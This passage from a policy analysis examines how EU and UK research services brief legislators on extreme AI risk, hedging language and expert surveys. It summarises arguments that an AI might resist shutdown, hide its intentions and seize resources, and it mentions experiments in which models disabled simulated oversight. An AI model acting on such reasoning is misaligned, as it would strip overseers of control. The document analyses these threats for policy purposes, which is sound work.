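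POST has not published such a paper since POSTbrief 57, and the choice of interviewees will largely determine what a new one contains. POST could now talk to people at the AI Security Institute who have tested the models, as well as to the academics and campaigners it consulted in 2023 and specialists who doubt that AI will lead to extinction. The rule against routine updating will be harder to get around. The institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the most advanced models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were ahead of this trend. At that rate, a POST briefing that was accurate about those abilities on publication would understate them by half within five months and by about four-fifths within a year.

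## How did the European Parliamentary Research Service treat extreme AI risk?

In March 2018, EPRS gave legislators the full argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people across the whole range of intellectual abilities. This was five years before the extinction statement and almost eight before the House of Lords Library's briefing on loss of control. The argument appeared in a collection of essays that EPRS had invited four academics to write. When EPRS staff wrote about AI under their own names, they told members much less about extreme risk.

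### Who writes for EPRS

The Members' Research Service, one part of EPRS, answers members' questions and writes short papers signed by its analysts, including the two-page "At a glance" notes. The Scientific Foresight Unit is in a separate directorate, for impact assessment, and works for the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA). The panel chooses the projects, and the unit's administrators write the papers or hire outside authors and supervise them. The Parliament's policy departments, which are not part of EPRS, commission studies for particular committees. The Parliament offers all of this work through one "Think Tank" web page.

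The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) compiled a list of the Parliament's AI publications that labels each title, for example with "STOA", "MRS" for the Members' Research Service, or a committee's abbreviation. The list includes at least five STOA papers from March 2019. An MEP who finds one of these papers through a search engine will not see the label.

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) prints much the same disclaimer on all of these papers, stating that the content is the "sole responsibility" of the authors and that readers should not take any opinions as an official position of the Parliament. The disclaimer does not show whether a paper is an analyst's summary of the literature or a professor's personal opinion. Readers need the title page or the catalogue entry for that. The entry for *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018) includes the words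 "External author" and describes the contents as "four opinion pieces".

Commissioning papers from outside experts lets a neutral office publish views that its staff could not express themselves. An administrator who wrote that superintelligence was impossible, or that it might kill everyone, would be taking sides in a dispute on which MEPs may have to vote. Inviting a professor to defend each view avoids this, as long as the professors are chosen fairly. Readers also get each full argument from someone who believes it, rather than a brief summary. Similarly, the European Commission's research centre published Vanschoren's *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) with a notice that its contents may not reflect the Commission's position.

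The drawback is that nobody has to decide whether one essay has refuted another, so an MEP with no training in the subject must do it.

### The four essays of 2018

The collection began when María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal MEP on the STOA panel, asked for an event on whether people could be optimistic about AI. STOA held it on 19 October 2017, and the psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on human progress. Four speakers from different disciplines followed, according to *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017), a post on the EPRS blog. The speakers then turned their remarks into essays. Philip Boucher, the administrator in charge, gave them "carte blanche" on argument and style, according to his introduction, reprinted by the news site PubAffairs Bruxelles. The Parliament also issued an official Spanish edition,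 *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018).

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, argued that superintelligence would not happen. He answered three common beliefs with three "laws" of AI. He rejected the belief that a self-modifying AI will keep getting cleverer, arguing that intelligence grows only under pressure from new and varied problems, with a reward for solving them. A police system that reads number plates would not become more intelligent even if it could rewrite its own code, because it would face no such pressure. He also rejected the belief that more computing power will produce more intelligence, arguing that structure matters more than size. He cited the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results showing that no algorithm beats all others on every problem, and concluded that each new kind of problem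 needs a new design.

Bentley's last law concerns testing. An AI that recognises objects by one feature with ten possible values, such as colour, can distinguish ten kinds of object. With two such features it can distinguish 100, and with 100 features it can distinguish 10^100, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Any change to the design may break something that used to work, so engineers have to test everything again, and in the worst case the testing grows exponentially. Bentley added that there was no evidence a superintelligent machine would want to hurt people, and that humans would shape it to suit their needs, as they have shaped cats and dogs.

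Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at Oxford, wrote that AI might speed up science, help states monitor arms control agreements, and free people from work they dislike. These benefits depended on solving the "control problem", which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend without misreading them, doing damage while learning, or resisting human control. Brundage assumed a solution and did not estimate the odds of finding one. Brundage thought the AI of the time was unlikely to evade a shutdown, but wrote that nobody could say for certain that humans would survive to enjoy advanced AI.

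Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, argued that the danger deserved serious attention. He asked whether superintelligence was possible and what it would do if it arrived. The case that it is possible assumes that the human mind is a product of physical processes. Evolution is unlikely to have hit on the most intelligent possible arrangement of matter, so better arrangements probably exist, and a computer could in principle simulate one. On timing, Häggström cited a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Their median date for human-level AI was 2050, and their median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years was 50%. Häggström did not mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied. But he concluded that the answers varied too much for anyone to hold a firm belief about the date, including that it must be far away.

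To predict what such a machine would do, Häggström used a theory by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. It holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine might pursue a goal that people find pointless, such as making as many paper clips as possible. It also holds that machines with very different final goals would adopt some of the same intermediate goals, because those help with nearly everything. A paper clip machine makes more paper clips if nobody switches it off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even though no programmer gave it a wish to survive. For the same reason, it would acquire resources, improve its own software, and hide its intentions until it could overcome opposition. It would also resist being given a new goal, because it would judge the change by how many paper clips would result. Häggström said the theory was open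 to revision. He wanted research to start at once on how to give machines acceptable goals, since it might take decades.

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, addressed 15 recommendations to the EU. They included a European charter on AI, a ban on research into autonomous offensive weapons, and a ban on research that risked creating conscious machines, because such machines might suffer. He came closest to discussing superintelligence when he asked in what circumstances it would be rational to abandon a line of research. One of his examples was the explosive development of self-improving systems that are not reliably aligned with human values. Influenza researchers had voluntarily paused work that made viruses more transmissible, and he thought AI researchers could in principle do the same. He ended with the rule that expensive precautions are worth taking against unlikely risks if enough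 is at stake, which came from a policy paper he had written with five others. He later published a much longer version of the essay, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*.

### Where the authors disagreed

Bentley and Häggström directly contradicted each other, and only Häggström responded to the other's argument. He pointed out that an algorithm with open-ended problem-solving ability already exists in the human brain, and he thought it was dogmatic faith to be certain that engineers would never find another.

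This is a good reply to Bentley's argument about structure. The no free lunch theorems describe an average over every possible problem, including problems with no pattern, so they imply little about the much smaller set that people face. The brain handles a great many of those problems with one design. Later AI development has also weakened Bentley's argument. He wrote that no existing AI could use one method to process speech, learn a complex video game and plan a company's investments. Developers now train single models that handle speech, write software and draft business plans, without a new design for each task.

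His point about testing has held up better. Developers still cannot test a model against everything it will meet. But this limit slows AI down only if companies refuse to release models they have not fully tested, and they have already released such models.

At the workshop, Pinker said that a machine with the goal of surviving might destroy people to achieve it, and that the solution was to avoid building such stupid systems. Häggström answered that a clever enough machine would probably adopt survival as an intermediate goal even if nobody had programmed it to. Pinker also worried that adding another threat to nuclear war and climate change might make people give up on the future. Häggström replied that this argument for ignoring the risk was unnecessary if the risk was imaginary, and that staying silent about a real one could get everyone killed.

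In 2018 both sides relied on theory because researchers had barely begun to test whether AI systems would resist control. In later laboratory experiments, models disabled simulated oversight, which closely resembles Häggström's paper clip example. The experiments were contrived, but they provide the kind of evidence his essay lacked.

### How EPRS presented the disagreement

The collection opened with a foreword by Giménez Barbat, who sided with Bentley. She warned politicians against legislating on problems that do not exist and blamed exaggerated fears of superintelligence on an inherited tendency to pessimism. She cited Bentley's view that the existential threat was a myth, and added that the idea of robots wanting to rule the world was pure science fiction. She took only an estimate of AI's economic value from Häggström's essay, so someone who read only the foreword would have thought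 he was writing about growth. The Spanish edition of the foreword gives that estimate as 30 billion dollars, but the figure in the essay is 50 trillion.

Boucher was more balanced. His introduction contrasted Elon Musk's warning of an existential threat with Bill Gates's belief that AI would make people more productive and creative. He wrote that any single rational position would be "more nuanced than unbridled optimism or crippling fear". But Musk's and Gates's views are compatible, because a technology can raise productivity and also endanger humanity. A position between hope and fear also does little to help an MEP answer the question that divided Bentley and Häggström, because engineers either can or cannot build a superintelligent machine.

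The blog post *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018) listed a "human-free earth" among the "extreme predictions" that sometimes came up in debates on AI. Boucher suggested that scholars from different disciplines struggle to resolve their disagreements because they lack a common language. The collection's essays offer little support for this. Pinker and Bentley come from different disciplines, and both dismissed the risk. The AI researchers in Häggström's survey shared a discipline, but the dates they gave were spread across the century and beyond. Because computer scientists disagreed with one another, an MEP could not settle the question by trusting the technical experts over the philosophers.

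The back cover carries an endorsement from Pinker, who wrote that many hopes and fears about AI were "barely grounded in reality". It does not mention that Pinker took part in the workshop or that one of the essays criticises him at length. Häggström (2024) recalled that he had discussed optimism and pessimism only because the words were prominent in the framing and marketing of the event. In 2017 he had treated both as departures from the evidence, so someone who thought a good outcome was 99% likely was not automatically an optimist.

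Despite this framing, the collection was a better source on extreme risk than most of what CRS, GAO and POST published later. The title itself contains the question. Each claim has a named author and references, so readers can see that Bentley was certain and Häggström was not. Metzinger could also recommend what the EU should ban, which a CRS analyst could not do.

### "A speculated and unlikely future"

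In *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a STOA briefing, Boucher (2019) compared tools for the early diagnosis of cancer with "self-replicating robots" that could have extreme implications for humanity "centuries from now". He called the cancer tools "a fact" and the robots "a speculated and unlikely future". He asked people on all sides to ground their arguments in specific methods, contexts, timeframes and probabilities.

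That is a sensible test, but the passage on robots would fail it. Boucher called the future unlikely but gave no probability, and put it centuries away without saying who thought so. Nobody in the 2018 collection had based an argument on self-replicating robots. Häggström's argument depended only on software, and his survey put human-level AI within a few decades. A member who read the briefing but not the collection would have seen the version of the claim that is easiest to dismiss. Five years later, EU legislators put AI models that make copies of themselves on an official list of risks to watch.

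*The ethics of artificial intelligence*, one of two studies STOA published in 2020, reviewed ethical questions about AI and the guidelines that organisations around the world had written. STOA hired a team from the University of the West of England to write it for the European Parliamentary Research Service. The team found existential risk among the concerns in those guidelines and explained it by citing the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks. The institute argued that the danger comes from AI's competence, not malice, just as engineers who flood a valley for a hydroelectric dam have nothing against the ants that live there. This is a short version of Häggström's argument, and again it reached MEPs through outside researchers quoting someone else.

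Boucher (2020) followed in June with his own study, *Artificial intelligence*, in which he promised members an account of the full range of "current and speculative techniques". He sorted AI into older systems that follow hand-written rules, newer ones that learn from data, and future ones that were still only ideas. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the last group, and thought that it was impossible with current technology and would need a fundamental breakthrough. He treated the suggestion that AI might escape human control as an interesting but speculative question about developments that might never happen.

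It was fair to call the idea speculative in 2020, and Boucher explained why he did. CRS gave no reasons when it forecast in 2021 that general AI was at least a decade away. But "speculative" can mean either that the evidence is thin or that the event is improbable, and Boucher had combined the two meanings in 2019 when he called the future "speculated and unlikely". Thin evidence about a danger is a reason to be unsure of its probability, but not a reason to think the probability is low.

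### The note of March 2023

The Members' Research Service took up the subject as ChatGPT became famous. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), an At a glance note, divided AI into narrow systems and AGI, and described the models behind ChatGPT as "a new wave of AGI technologies". Less than three years earlier, Boucher's study had treated AGI as out of reach, and the note's only explanation for the change was one sentence about rapid technological breakthroughs. Most researchers did not use the term that way. An MEP who learned from the note that AGI meant systems like ChatGPT would have struggled to understand why anyone thought AGI might end civilisation.

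The note covers many risks but does not mention extinction or loss of control. Madiega attributed nearly all of the risks to other sources. "Studies have documented" that language models can discriminate, leak personal information and mislead people. "Privacy experts stress" one set of problems, and "some experts warn" that AI could disrupt the creative industries. Madiega also reported that GPT-4, then the newest model, was better than its predecessors at giving illicit advice.

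Madiega wrote in the note that AI experts were calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The call came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute had published nine days earlier, in which the signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Madiega left out that reason for the pause. Two paragraphs later, Madiega listed the institute as a stakeholder that wanted the EU's planned AI law to cover general-purpose models. Members could not tell from the note that the same organisation was campaigning for both the pause and the wider law, or that both campaigns grew out of a fear of extreme risk.

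### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopted the AI Act in 2024, with rules for general-purpose models that the Commission had not originally proposed. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

The closest legal category in the Act to "catastrophic risk" is systemic risk. Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many people or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies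 build on the model.

An engineered epidemic would meet this definition, and widespread discrimination by a popular model might too, though few people would call that a catastrophe. The definition also includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm, so regulators do not have to wait until the harm has happened. This is a lower evidence threshold than GAO's auditors usually use.

The examples are in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recitals do not create duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles that do. Recital 110 first lists major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes and to public and economic security. It then lists risks that "international approaches" have so far identified. These include "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase governments had agreed at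 Bletchley in 2023. They also include offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, chain reactions that could affect a whole city, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as making weapons easier to develop.

Even the law attributes the most alarming risks to others. EU legislators recorded that international bodies thought the possibility of AI escaping control needed attention, but they did not themselves find that this might happen.

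Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's order. The Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) described two tiers, with baseline duties for all general-purpose models and extra safety and security duties for the most capable ones.

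A code of practice explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) was meant to be "future-proof" and to suit models that did not exist yet. Under the final code of July 2025, companies must always assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, reported that early drafts had also put violations of fundamental rights on the mandatory list, and that civil society groups attacked the decision to move them to a lower category.

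### From opinion to law, with the danger left out

By August 2025, EPRS analysts could describe biological weapons and loss of control as risks that companies had to assess under EU rules, so they no longer needed to rely on an expert's opinion to mention them. If official status decides what a research service reports, as it largely seems to at CRS, these risks should have appeared in the notes on the Act.

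Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) wrote *The European Union's AI code of practice* a few weeks after the code was finished. They accurately told members that a general-purpose model can carry systemic risk if it meets the conditions in Article 51, but that article sets out the computing threshold and the rules on designation without describing any danger. A member who looked it up would have learned which models were covered but not what they might do. Harris's 2025 report for CRS likewise gave a threshold for training a model without explaining the fear behind it.

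Marcelin and Apraxine chose copyright as their worked example of the code. They spent two paragraphs on it, including the details of robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a website to leave alone. They counted 40 measures in the code, five of them on copyright. Thirty-two are in the chapter on safety and security, and they explained none of those. Copyright was a reasonable choice in that it affects every provider, whereas only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under the safety chapter. Rights-holders and technology companies were also lobbying on opposite sides of it. But the dispute over fundamental rights would have illustrated conflicting interests equally well, and it would have shown members what the code treats as a systemic risk.

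At the end, Marcelin and Apraxine quoted experts who believed that the code could "set the standard for future AI safety rules worldwide", without having explained what dangers those rules would protect against.

The next note came closer to discussing extreme risk. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) wrote in March that "the AI Act considers that some GPAI [general-purpose AI] models pose systemic risks", and gave as examples "negative effects on democratic processes or on public and economic security". These examples come from the opening of recital 110, two sentences before the recital mentions weapons and issues of control.

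| Risk | In recital 110 | On the code's list of risks to assess | In the August 2025 note | In the March 2026 note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation or disinformation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harm to democratic processes | Yes | Not as a separate item | No | Yes |
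| Harm to public and economic security | Yes | Not as a separate item | No | Yes |

The Act changed how these analysts wrote about risk. In 2023 Madiega attributed risks to studies and experts, while in 2025 and 2026 the analysts explained systemic risk as a legal category. In both periods they left out the most serious dangers. An official act may make it easier for a research service to mention a risk, but its analysts still choose which parts of the act to describe.

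The March 2026 note had room to name extreme risks, even though an At a glance note has about two pages and these two were about a code and a system of enforcement. Its bracket already gave two examples, and "biological weapons or loss of control" would have been shorter than the phrase Marcelin used. Most readers would take "negative effects on democratic processes" to mean interference in elections, and would not guess that the law also covers an AI that its developers cannot switch off. EPRS also answers members privately and publishes longer papers, so the two notes are not all the advice it gives.

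The same note says that the scientific panel advises the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, but does not mention that the panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. If a model began to resist its developers, such an alert would be one of the main ways for independent scientists to make the Commission act, and MEPs overseeing the Act might want to know whether the panel had ever issued one.

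Superintelligence does appear in other material from the EU institutions. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), through which they share work on long-term trends, covered it in a foresight paper on AI, quantum technology and cybersecurity. ESPAS wrote that AGI would be able to perform any complex intellectual task that a human can, and "could then potentially evolve" into superintelligence, depending on scientific advances and policymakers' choices. The Parliament takes part in ESPAS, but the paper is not an EPRS publication. MEPs have also heard the argument in person, for example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell at an event described in PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*.

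### How EPRS handles a forecast about jobs

In July 2026 the Members' Research Service published Pape's *The debate on AI and jobs*, a long briefing on what forecasters expected AI to do to employment. Those effects are also uncertain, and Pape covered them much more carefully than Madiega or Marcelin had covered extreme risk.

Pape named most of the forecasters. The International Labour Organization classed 3.3% of the world's jobs as highly exposed to generative AI. The World Economic Forum predicted that AI-related trends would create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million. Pape gave the range where estimates differed, such as 5% to 60% for jobs exposed to AI, and explained that studies based on which tasks AI could automate tend to overestimate job losses. Pape also cited an estimate that existing technology could automate 58% of working hours in Europe, with a warning that this showed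 what was feasible and did not predict how much employers would automate or how many jobs would be lost.

Some of the material was as speculative as anything Boucher had set aside in 2020. Pape cited a model in which AI raises employment in Europe by up to about 14% by 2040. The outlook section described a proposal to prepare for an "AI jobs apocalypse" with measures such as taxes on excessive corporate profits. It ended with Pope Leo XIV's warning that the use of AI is not morally neutral. Pape also noted that technology companies have an interest in highlighting AI's benefits.

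The same methods would work for loss of control without much difficulty. An analyst could name the researchers who expect it and those who do not, give the range of their estimates, and explain that they disagree partly because some are judging today's systems and others the systems of 2035. Pape distinguishes what AI could do from what employers will adopt. The International AI Safety Report makes a very similar distinction between an AI system's capability to escape control and its propensity and opportunity to do so.

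The two risks also differ in the evidence available. Economists can compare a forecast of job losses with hiring data, and Pape had some, including a 16% relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in affected jobs. Nobody has statistics on how often people permanently lose control of advanced AI. But Pape reported the job forecasts before the data had settled the matter, noting that the evidence captures "only early signals", that the effect on total employment is still uncertain, and that some researchers trace the fall in entry-level hiring to a period before generative AI.

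Pape mentioned AI agents only as something that could speed up changes in the labour market. By that July, the Act's rules had for almost a year required companies to assess whether their most capable models might escape control. Recital 110 lists a model's ability to act on its own among the factors that affect systemic risk.

Companies may soon supply dated forecasts of extreme risk. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that in April 2026 the Commission and signatories of the code discussed a proposal for providers to estimate when their future models might pass the highest level of systemic risk. If companies share those estimates with legislators, EPRS will have dated forecasts from named sources and an official reason to report them. It will also need to apply Pape's caution about interested parties, since each company would be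 predicting when its own products will become dangerous.

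## What do phrases such as "some experts argue" tell a legislator?

Pape's briefing on jobs gave MEPs named forecasters and ranges of figures. On catastrophic risk, analysts at all four services relied mostly on hedges. A hedge protects an office from claiming too much, but it should also give readers some idea of how probable the danger is and how many experts believe in it. Most hedges in these briefings give little indication of either.

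### Five kinds of hedge

The House of Lords Library's January 2026 briefing contains four kinds of hedge within a few paragraphs. The last example in the table is the Government Office for Science's 2023 wording.

| Hedge | Example | What a reader learns about probability | What a reader learns about the share of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | "could evade human oversight and control" | It is above zero | Nothing |
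| Attribution | "some experts argue" | Nothing | At least two hold the view |
| Declared disagreement | "there is also debate" | Nothing | Each side has at least one member |
| Declared ignorance | "it is not known" | Nobody has a settled estimate | Nothing |
| Inability to exclude | "insufficient evidence to rule out" | Nobody has shown that it is zero | Nothing |

Saying that AI "could" cause an existential catastrophe means only that it is possible. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks it is effectively zero. Anyone whose estimate falls between theirs can agree that AI "could" cause one.

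Naming the experts would let readers check who they are, but not how likely those experts think a catastrophe is. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. A legislator who knows Christiano's work still has to guess whether "meaningful" is 2% or 40%. The same week, an Anthropic researcher gave a figure, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Even that figure is unclear, because a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone is a weaker claim than a 10% chance that it will.

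"There is debate" is true whether a field is split 99 to 1 or evenly. "It is not known" is often the most honest of the five phrases, but readers can interpret it to fit what they already believe. A sceptical member may take it to mean that there is no evidence of a problem, and a worried one that nobody has checked.

### Words with fixed meanings

Intelligence agencies have had the same difficulty. In 1951 American analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. He asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

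US intelligence analysts now follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven pairs of terms. British analysts use a similar list called the probability yardstick. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, has its own likelihood scale. The table shows the term an analyst would use for the same probability under each system. For the IPCC, it gives the narrowest of the seven main terms that applies.

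| Probability | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Almost no chance, or remote | Remote chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 48% | Roughly even chance | Realistic possibility | About as likely as not |
| 70% | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |

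A fixed vocabulary works only if readers know which one the writer is using. On the British yardstick, "highly unlikely" means a chance of roughly 10% to 20%. The Government Office for Science reported that many experts thought an existential threat from AI "highly unlikely". A minister used to intelligence papers could have read that as a one-in-seven chance of catastrophe, while most other people would have taken it to mean almost no chance.

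These scales are also least precise at low probabilities, where precision matters most for catastrophic risk. On the yardstick, "remote chance" covers everything from just above zero to about 5%. It would include a 1 in 20 chance of a plane crashing, which few people would call remote, and it would cover both of the hypothetical experts whose estimates of 1 in 20 and 1 in 100,000 were a problem for GAO's risk formula.

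Intelligence analysts and the climate panel's scientists judge probabilities themselves, then choose the word that matches. A CRS or POST analyst reports other people's judgements, and would exceed that role by calling human extinction "very unlikely". But legislative researchers could easily adopt two of their habits. ICD 203 requires intelligence analysts to separate the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the judgement, and not to put both in one sentence. Boucher's 2019 phrase "speculated and unlikely future" mixes the two. The climate panel's scientists also grade how far experts agree, as low, medium or high, alongside the strength of the evidence. A member would learn more from "low agreement, limited evidence" than from "some experts argue".

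### How readers interpret the words

Readers misinterpret probability words even when a published scale defines them. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages for their 2014 study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Respondents read statements from the climate panel's reports and estimated the probabilities that the writers had in mind. Their estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. Results improved when the researchers printed the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". But even then, only 40% of people gave figures that matched the panel's definitions, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that people's own views of the events may have influenced their answers. In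 American research, readers' interpretations varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change.

Budescu nevertheless favoured printing words and numbers together. Budescu (2016) also advised the panel to let authors narrow a range when the data allowed it, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)" where the default was 60% to 85%.

Readers also interpret the same phrase differently depending on context. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* reports that people take a "slight chance" of rain to mean a higher probability in London than in Madrid, because they adjust for how often it rains in each city. *Lost in Translation?*, a comparison of British and Chinese readers, reports that people also tend to assign a higher probability to the same phrase when the outcome is severe. These two effects conflict in the case of human extinction. It has never happened,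 which should lower a reader's estimate, but no outcome is more severe, which should raise it. A writer can't know in advance which effect will be stronger for a particular member. The British and Chinese readers also interpreted the climate panel's terms differently, which is a warning for EPRS, whose readers work in 24 official languages.

Two expressions with the same numerical meaning can leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* distinguishes positive terms such as "a chance", which draw attention to the possibility that something will happen, from negative terms such as "unlikely", which draw attention to the possibility that it won't. People who finish the sentence "There is a chance of flood, because…" normally give reasons to expect a flood. An analyst who must convey a 5% risk of losing control of AI therefore chooses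 between "there is a small chance" and "it is very unlikely", neither of which is neutral.

A research service may worry that admitting uncertainty, or putting numbers on it, will reduce readers' trust, but two studies found little loss. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in all, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with either no uncertainty, a verbal warning that the figure might be wrong, or a numerical range. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was verbal. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) tested numerical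 ranges on 10,519 people in several countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Trust in the number may have dropped a little, and trust in its source did not change.

These results weaken the case for treating vague words as the safe option. But they do not show that readers would accept a range of 0% to 70% for human extinction as calmly as a margin of error on a migration figure, and the studies weren't designed to test legislators. The nearest evidence comes from survey experiments with national security professionals, which Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser published in 2017. Officials who received probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky action, and more willing to gather further information, than those who received words. But when officials estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made their overconfidence worse. This supports giving members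 other people's numbers, along with the spread, and not asking them to produce their own.

### One expert from each side

Analysts often follow "some experts argue" with "others disagree", or cite one source from each side, as the Lords Library did for superintelligence. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how this affects readers who already know exactly how many experts are on each side.

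In his first experiments, participants saw how many critics had given each of ten films a good, mixed or bad review, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Nearly all the critics liked five of the films, and they were divided on the other five. Some participants also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews of each film, with a label explaining how Koehler had chosen them. The excerpts gave almost no information beyond the counts, but people who read them distinguished less sharply between the acclaimed films and the divisive ones. The effect was 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations, and it was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip it.

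Koehler then moved to economic policy, with 393 participants in the final analysis. Each saw one statement and the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On the panel, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel economy rules for cars, while 38% agreed and 36% disagreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About half the participants also read one comment from each side. For statements that economists largely accepted, the comments made the panel seem much less united and made participants less inclined to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. The comments made little difference for statements that divided economists.

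That last result suggests that a pair of opposing quotations probably distorts members' views of AI extinction risk less than their views of climate change, because experts are divided over extinction. The risk of distortion is greater where AI experts mostly agree, as they did in 2025 that existing systems could not escape human control. The order of the quotations can matter too. In Koehler's study, people were readier to see a basis for policy if the first comment came from an economist who agreed with the statement (an average of 3.25 on a five-point scale, against 2.87). An analyst who always puts the warning before the doubt, or the reverse, may unintentionally tilt the briefing.

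In more recent experiments on climate change, people gave less weight to a contrarian after reading a clear statement of where most experts stand, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. But Koehler's participants misjudged the agreement even when they had exact percentages, so such a statement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Who are the "some experts"?

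The Lords Library told peers that "some experts argue that loss of control could present an existential risk" if AI controlled systems such as weapons or finance. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) provides survey evidence on how many researchers share that fear. In October 2023, the survey team emailed everyone they could reach who had published in six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses responded (15%).

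They asked about extinction in three ways, each to a different random group. The first group, of 1,321 researchers, estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median was 5%. Another 655 answered the same question about the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The remaining 661 answered the question closest to the Lords Library's sentence, which was how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%.

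About half of the researchers who answered the question about control gave a probability of 10% or more, and across all the versions a majority gave at least 5%. The Library's sentence attributes to "some experts" only the claim that loss of control *could* be an existential risk. Most of the researchers surveyed would accept that claim, so the wording makes a common opinion sound like a fringe one. Only a minority think catastrophe is more likely than not, and the sentence doesn't mention that view.

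Just over two-thirds of the same researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. A briefing that reported only their answers on extinction would give members a one-sided account of the researchers' views.

Newer surveys are harder to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a method in which experts give estimates over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But the examples of catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina alone caused losses above $100 billion. A member who took "catastrophic" to mean mass death would misunderstand the result. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026)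 reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38% preferred faster progress. The questions differ too much for the two surveys to show a trend.

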